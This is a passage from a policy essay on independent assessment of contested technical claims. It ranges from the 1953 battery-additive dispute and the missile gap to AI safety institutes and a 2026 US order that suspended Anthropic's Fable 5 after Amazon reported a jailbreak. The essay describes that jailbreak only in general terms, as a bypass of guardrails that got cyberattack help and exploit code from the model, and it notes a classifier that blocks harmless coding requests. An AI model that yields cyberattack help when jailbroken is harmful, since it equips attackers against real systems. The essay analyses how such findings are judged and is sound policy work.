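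Weeks had a fair point about the bureau's power, since a small firm could hardly survive a federal laboratory's verdict that its only product was worthless. The bureau had also used that power carelessly. It had broken its usual policy by letting the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against battery additives, publish the federal bureau's findings about AD-X2 by name. It had also asked the group whether it should revise its own leaflet. These were reasons to change how the bureau published its results, but they had no bearing on whether the powder worked.

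The law did not protect Astin, because the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will. Astin kept his job because Weeks needed the cooperation of people he could not command. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, and its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed during the review. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. About 85% of the bureau's work was for defence, and the head of its weapons research warned that losing staff would set back the country's work on guided missiles. On 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, Weeks postponed it.

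Weeks reinstated Astin in August, after the bureau's visiting committee, another group of outside scientists, unanimously urged him to. The academy's committee reported on 30 October. It called the bureau's battery testing excellent and found that the data supported the bureau's view of AD-X2. The report vindicated Astin, but he already had his job back, and Bronk's refusal to start the review without him had done more to save it.

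The bureau did less well on the other points. NIST found no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban on the bureau's battery publications, which staff had stored in an attic. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order two months before the academy's committee reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, dismissed its case against Ritchie in 1956, after an examiner decided that the users' testimony balanced the scientific evidence. The bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products, which protected it from such disputes but left the public with one fewer impartial source of product tests.

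### The missile gap

Astin's bureau had nothing to gain from the failure of AD-X2. In the dispute over Soviet missiles that began a few years later, the assessors included military services whose budgets depended on the answer.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The intelligence agencies prepared joint estimates, in which any agency that disagreed could record its own figure. The table shows their forecasts and later estimates of the Soviet ICBM force in 1961.

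| Source | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force intelligence, November 1959 | 250, with 185 on launchers |
| Joint estimate, early 1960 | 140–200 on launchers |
| Air Force, August 1960 | About 200 |
| CIA, August 1960 | About 150 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 launchers |
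| Number historians now accept | About 4 launchers |

The Air Force ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, so a large Soviet force was its best argument for more of both. Weapons and Warfare calls the Air Force's intelligence chief the worst offender among officers who used the scare to raise the Pentagon's budget. The Navy was building missile submarines, which did not need to match Soviet launchers in number, and a low Soviet figure weakened the case for the Air Force's programme. The Army also competed with the Air Force for money, but it was developing a weapon to shoot down Soviet missiles, which a high figure could have helped justify. Its low estimate therefore deserved somewhat more trust than the Navy's.

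The CIA bought no missiles, yet its estimate was much closer to the Air Force's than to the Army's. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the joint estimates contributed to the scare, but blames the scare mainly on the effect of the Soviet successes of 1957 on everyone, including the estimators. The agency was defending its own record, but this explanation is plausible, because an analyst whom Sputnik had surprised would fear missing another Soviet advance more than raising a false alarm. British analysts, who had much the same intelligence and no stake in the American budget, made better estimates of the ICBM force because they started from different assumptions. But they did poorly on shorter-range missiles for most of the period, so having no stake did not make them reliable in general.

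The Soviet Union's first ICBM was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders deployed only a few and waited for a better one. All the American agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union would build it in large numbers. The three figures from August 1960 average 133, more than 30 times the true number. Competing interests made the agencies' estimates differ but did not correct the agencies' shared assumption.

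The government already had a better answer. In early 1960 a small group from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and NSA reviewed the evidence on launch sites and found only one that was operational, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Its chairman, an Army officer, reported this to Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. In response, officials set up a permanent group to search every possible site. This was reasonable, because American aircraft had photographed only a small part of the Soviet Union. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, explained in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that nobody could judge the size of the missile force without looking at a great deal of territory, which the U-2 spy plane could not do.

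Satellites could locate Soviet ICBM sites. The first successful Corona satellite returned its film in August 1960, and within a year analysts had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. They knew what to look for because the launch sites resembled those at the test range. The joint estimate of September 1961, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lists five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, some of them unfinished.

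This was enough to reject the old figures. The analysts assumed eight launchers per complex, so a force of 160 would have needed 20 complexes. If each had an even chance of being in the area covered, the analysts would have found five or fewer only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes that the Soviet Union had not put its missiles mainly in areas the satellites had yet to photograph. The same photographs confirmed the estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, so the analysts were not simply cutting every number.

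Even then, the Air Force maintained that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963, when the other agencies expected it to have 75 to 125. Politicians were slow to accept the correction too. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. When his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no sign of a gap, the White House said it was too early to tell. The administration publicly dropped the claim that October.

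### CAISI's money and standing

The National Bureau of Standards is now NIST, which houses CAISI. The centre therefore sits in the department that forced Astin out.

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns would have been judging his former employer's models, which was a legitimate concern, but the usual remedy is to keep an official out of particular decisions. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the head of NIST was also running the centre, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. Supporters of the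 change hope it will bring the centre more influence and money. The change also makes it easier for the president's staff to learn of an unwelcome finding before anyone else.

The centre is small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, and a federal loan added about $5 million. The Associated Press, which didn't count the loan, puts its budget at an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer, which did, puts it at about a sixth. Both figures imply that AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

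Nobody has to act on the centre's findings. In June 2026, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. The centre had apparently tested one of the restricted models only days before, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results had little influence on it.

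The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, a claim that overlooks its recent assessments of Chinese models. But given the pause that officials ordered in June, the centre's silence about American models is very weak evidence of whether they are dangerous.

A bill to put the centre into law passed the House science committee unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Congress would still have to appropriate any money separately. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but by itself it would not stop a president from removing the centre's head. Astin's case shows this, since a law had established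 his bureau half a century earlier.

The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and nuclear weapons laboratories, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business may conflict with safety. The centre would then have a different cabinet secretary to please, and the Energy Department has its own agreements with AI companies.

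### AISI's influence without powers

AISI is better funded and has more influence than its American counterpart. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none that the American body found. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so AISI's findings can reach the top of government quickly.

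This influence doesn't make AISI independent. It is part of a government department, whose ministers control its budget and can change its remit, as they did in 2025. An adviser to the prime minister may also find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses him. AISI has no regulatory powers of its own, so it can't make a company fix a weakness. It can't make a company hand over a model either, as the White House's intervention in September showed.

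### The EU AI Office

The European Union has given its assessor legal powers that Britain and the United States have withheld from theirs. The AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and puts extra duties on the makers of those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may evaluate a model to check whether its maker is obeying the law or to investigate such a risk. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including access to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

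The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

A scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act. The Act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI developers, and in 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" explaining why. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to.

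| Body | Who controls its head | Who pays | Who can hold back a finding | Who must act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Bureau of Standards, 1953 | President and commerce secretary | Congress, defence agencies | Commerce secretary | Nobody |
| CAISI | Commerce Department, White House | Congress, a federal loan | Commerce Department, White House | Nobody |
| AISI | Its government department | The same department | Its government department | Nobody |
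| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | European Commission | Companies, if the Commission orders it |

The AI Office is stronger against companies than the others are, but no better protected from its own superiors. The Commission chooses the panel, runs the office and decides whether to impose a fine. It also wants Europe to attract AI investment and to stay on good terms with Washington. If it ignored an alert from the panel for those reasons, the panel could not overrule it.

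### Proposals for outside assessors

In 1953 the Federation of American Scientists led the public protest against Astin's dismissal. In October 2026 its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objected that the NSA's director both sets the secret benchmark for "covered" AI models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

The federation proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research and development centres, which universities and non-profit companies run for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres would assess the evaluation standards as a third party, but federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud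 computing services in a similar way. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

These centres can be independent of AI companies because their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks the burden is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff. Time may be the harder problem, because a two-week review would take almost half of the government's 30 days with a covered model. Reviewing the benchmark once, before any particular model arrives, would avoid most of that delay.

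The centres are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department would be hiring them to check one of its own agencies, the NSA, which sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Livermore laboratory is also a federally funded research centre, and its director blocked letters that would have corrected Edward Teller's claims about the X-ray laser. A centre could find a fault in the benchmark and be unable to tell anyone except the agency that made it.

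Obernolte has also worked with Representative Lori Trahan to draft a plan for private auditors. CAISI would license and oversee the auditors. Leading developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its advice. If developers chose and paid their own auditors, as companies do with accountants, an auditor that found too many problems might lose the next contract. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry.

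The federation's proposal would be stronger with two centres that answered to different departments, each with the right to send its findings directly to Congress. That would cost more, and two centres might share an assumption, as the Army and the Air Force did about Soviet missiles. But a second centre can catch a fault the first has missed or kept quiet about, as Los Alamos did with Livermore's X-ray laser.

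## When to act before the dispute is settled

Even an assessor that nobody can silence may need months to reach a verdict, and officials sometimes have to decide sooner. Their decision depends on how likely the claim is to be true and how much harm would result from wrongly accepting or rejecting it.

Let p be the probability that the capability exists. Acting against it costs C if it doesn't exist, and doing nothing costs L if it does. (L is the extra loss compared with having acted.) On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C and doing nothing costs p × L, so acting is cheaper when

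p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. An official who sees a 20% chance that the claim is true should act, even though it is probably false, because the expected loss is 0.8 from acting and 1.8 from doing nothing.

Officials usually have more than two options. Suppose a cheap precaution costs 0.1 if needless and prevents a third of the loss. Suppose also that a reliable test would take a month, during which a real capability would do 2 units of harm. The average costs are then:

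| Option | 5% chance it is real | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.45 | 1.80 | 4.50 |
| Take the precaution only | 0.40 | 1.28 | 3.05 |
| Act fully now | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Wait for the test, then decide | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At a probability of 20%, twice the threshold, waiting for the test is still better than acting now, because the choice depends on the harm done during the delay. That harm, 2, replaces L in the formula and raises the threshold to 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%. If the harm from delay were 5, the official should act at once. Even if the test had a 10% chance of each kind of error, the average loss from waiting would be 0.62, compared with 0.80 from acting now.

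The formula is easy to abuse because people who want action can exaggerate L. If L is 10,000 times C, the threshold is about 0.01%, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% one. Supporters of the hafnium weapon used a version of this argument. A huge possible loss is a good reason to fund a test, but it does little to justify building the factory without one.

### The German atomic bomb

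The Allies built their own atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did the experiment that revealed nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had excellent physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. In 1940 Germany captured a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor. These actions were weak evidence of a bomb programme, because a country that wanted only a power source might have done much the same.

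The possible loss was enormous, though. Frisch and Peierls had warned in 1940 that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb and that the best reply would be to threaten to use a similar one. Once the MAUD Committee had judged a bomb feasible, the Allies had to assume that German physicists might reach the same conclusion. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war. If facing a German bomb without having their own was a hundred times worse for the Allies than wasting that money, the project was worth funding once the chance of that outcome exceeded about 1%. Waiting for better evidence would have helped little, because a bomb took years to build and the Allies could not have made up the lost time.

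They also tried to slow the Germans down, and people died in the attempts. In November 1942, 41 men died in a failed glider raid on the Norwegian plant. Norwegian commandos wrecked its heavy-water equipment the following February without losing anyone. In February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegians. A much less dangerous precaution was to prepare radiation detectors for the Normandy landings, in case the Germans had contaminated the beaches.

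By early 1944, British intelligence thought German work on an atomic bomb had shrunk to small-scale research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer evidence. He had already set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the advancing armies to look for German laboratories, documents and physicists. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, knew many European physicists but had not worked on the bomb, so he could reveal little if the Germans captured him.

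In Strasbourg in November 1944, Goudsmit's team found papers belonging to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, which showed that the Germans were still struggling to build a working reactor. Some officials wondered whether the Germans had planted the papers, but in April 1945 the mission found the latest reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. It had never sustained a chain reaction, so the Germans had no plutonium for a bomb. They also had no plant for separating uranium-235, the other bomb material, in quantity.

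The Allies had therefore feared a bomb that Germany was nowhere near building. They were still right to start the Manhattan Project, because they could not have known this in 1941, and wrongly dismissing the threat would have been much worse than overestimating it. But this reasoning held only while the German threat was in doubt, and after Strasbourg the chance of a German bomb was too small to justify the project by itself. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 for this reason. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the project continued with Japan as the target, a purpose that needed its own justification.

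### DARPA's staged test of quantum computers

A government with more time can pay for information in stages. DARPA has done this since July 2024 in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which examines companies' plans for quantum computers. A large enough one could break much of today's encryption and simulate molecules that ordinary computers cannot. DARPA wants to know whether any approach can reach "utility scale" by 2033, meaning that the computer's work is worth more than it costs.

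| Stage | What the company does | Maximum award | Active companies, 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a complete machine and gives evidence that it is feasible | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | Plans the research, the prototypes and how to reduce the risks | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
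| C | Works with the government to check that the machine can be built and would work | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

To enter Stage A, the first round, companies submitted a written abstract and gave a day-long presentation to American quantum experts. DARPA chose nearly 20 of them (DARPA, 2025). It reopened Stage A in March 2026, mainly for newcomers with approaches it had not yet examined. They get six months to make their case, according to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026). DARPA excludes research that would mainly produce gradual improvements, and companies it has already funded can apply again if they have something distinct to offer.

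A false alarm in Stage A wastes at most $1 million, so DARPA can afford to admit ideas that will probably fail, which makes it less likely to miss one that works. DARPA has no fixed number of places to fill, so all of the companies could pass, or none.

DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will build a useful quantum computer by 2033. It argues that the companies face different obstacles, so one could fail without the others failing. If the six companies in Stage C had independent chances, each would need only about an 11% chance of success to give an even chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5). But their chances are not fully independent, because every design has to correct errors across a very large number of qubits. If that proves harder than expected, several could fail together.

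Outsiders can learn little from the list of companies. DARPA shares its detailed findings within the government. It also leaves a company off the list between the time the company finishes one stage and the time it signs a contract for the next, so a missing name is weak evidence that the company failed.

Microsoft has the most disputed design of the six. It hopes to make topological qubits from Majorana modes, unusual states of electrons at the ends of a tiny wire. Such qubits should protect information from local disturbances. In 2018 a Microsoft-backed group in Delft published a paper in *Nature* reporting strong evidence of Majorana modes. The group retracted the paper in 2021, after other physicists found that the group had left out data that weakened its case.

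In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip that it said used topological qubits. In its new *Nature* paper, the company claimed only to have measured a property of the device. According to the journal's published review file, the results were not evidence of Majorana modes. Microsoft replied that it had made progress since submitting the paper. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, also criticized the test that Microsoft uses to identify suitable devices. Microsoft rejected his argument that the same device could pass or fail depending on the range of measurements chosen.

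Earlier that month, DARPA had moved Microsoft and PsiQuantum into the last phase of a pilot programme, which had the same technical goals as Stage C. The decision is some evidence in Microsoft's favour, since DARPA's reviewers could ask for data that the company had not published. But they decided only that the plan deserved a closer look, and a critic who gave the design a 20% chance of success could reasonably agree with that. Stage C may settle the argument, but only for people allowed to see the results.

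Officials can protect their secrets before those results arrive. A foreign state can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a quantum computer, so waiting puts today's messages at risk even if the machine is years away. In 2024 NIST published its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

American officials gave themselves about a day to decide what to do about Fable 5. Anthropic had released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. The dispute was over whether Amazon's researchers had found a way to unlock Fable's ability to help attackers. Nobody disputed that such a model had this ability, because AISI had already watched an earlier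 model, Mythos Preview, complete a simulated network attack by itself.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about a jailbreak his researchers had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he raised it during a call about something else and that officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to raise a false alarm.

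Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. Six independent discoveries would be much stronger evidence than one, but it is not publicly known whether the others had tested Fable separately. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof".

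The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued on a series of calls that the problem was limited, but did not convince the officials.

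At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

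Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how the models would help them. His legal authority was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user abroad who sends Fable a question never receives the model itself, and that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

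### What the jailbreak exposed

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the government's side in public. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the jailbreak bypassed the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* likewise describes a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

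Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was narrow. It said the demonstration it had seen had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber skills, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases.

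Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the order to be lifted.

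If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's results were weak evidence that the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's special abilities, because a model without those abilities would have produced the same results. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the jailbreak could unlock them. To find out, a tester would have to use the jailbreak on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic said that the jailbreak exposed no such ability, but the company was defending its own product and did not publish a test of this kind. The NSA may have run one, but neither its findings nor Amazon's full report appears to be public.

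The accounts of Anthropic's conduct are also hard to reconcile. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and received no details in the first call. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model but offered to discuss the flaw, which officials could have taken as a refusal to fix it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved Fable's release, but a source close to the company had earlier said only that officials did not object.

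Officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos. The government had approved 111 organisations to use it, and Anthropic then added about 50. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the NSA was already pressing for export controls before Fable came out. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised these suspicions when they discussed the jailbreak. If they were a main reason for the order, repairing Fable's safeguards could not have resolved them.

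### The return of the models

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evidence in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Little of this information has become public.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable stayed off, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense because the government knew who would be using it.

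Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier succeeds over 99% of the time, and that anything that gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The second claim matters because a user making 100 independent attempts against a 99% block would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Fable passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless coding requests.

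According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own summary. If Anthropic's is accurate, CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards supports Anthropic's view that the order was unnecessary. It does not show what officials knew on 12 June, and CAISI had little influence on the decision anyway. Even so, when Congress asked in July who had assessed the models, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, pointed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, because the rules did not require them to.

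Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. He did not say which change had persuaded him, so the withdrawal is equally consistent with a real danger that Anthropic had fixed and with a false alarm.

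### What officials could have done on the first day

Officials did not need to be sure that the jailbreak was serious before acting. If it had given criminals or hostile states the full abilities of Mythos, the damage might have been far greater than the harm from a short interruption, so officials would have needed little evidence to justify acting. But although several less disruptive measures were already available, the order they chose led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 for everyone for two weeks and Fable for nearly three, including for people using the models to find and repair security flaws.

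Officials could have left Mythos 5 with the organisations they had approved. Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards had no bearing on vetted users of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. If officials distrusted the 50 organisations added later, they could have removed those and kept the original 111. Lutnick did something close to this two weeks later.

Officials could have asked Anthropic to send all of Fable's cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while they investigated. Anthropic's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, and the company could make the classifiers stricter. The number of hours this change would have taken is not public. It would have required Anthropic's cooperation, which officials say they did not get.

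A narrower export order would have done less good, because a foreign intelligence service could have posed as an ordinary customer. The rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that export-control letters like this one normally deal with named customers.

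Officials could also have begun the most useful test that afternoon by giving weaker models the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that evening that it had already found other models that could do them. The NSA or CAISI could have checked that claim and then tried the jailbreak on harder tasks.

If Anthropic would not restrict Fable voluntarily, an order that covered only Fable and expired after a few days would have given officials time to check whether the danger was real. Given the danger they described, I think that order would have been justified. An open-ended order on both models was harder to justify because, if the alarm was false, the harm from the order would keep growing while they investigated.

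Officials could make the next such decision faster if they had an agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would include scores for how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. The first two scores would help officials estimate L, and the last two the harm a delay would do. But all the named companies sell AI models and would benefit from low scores, so someone else should assign them.
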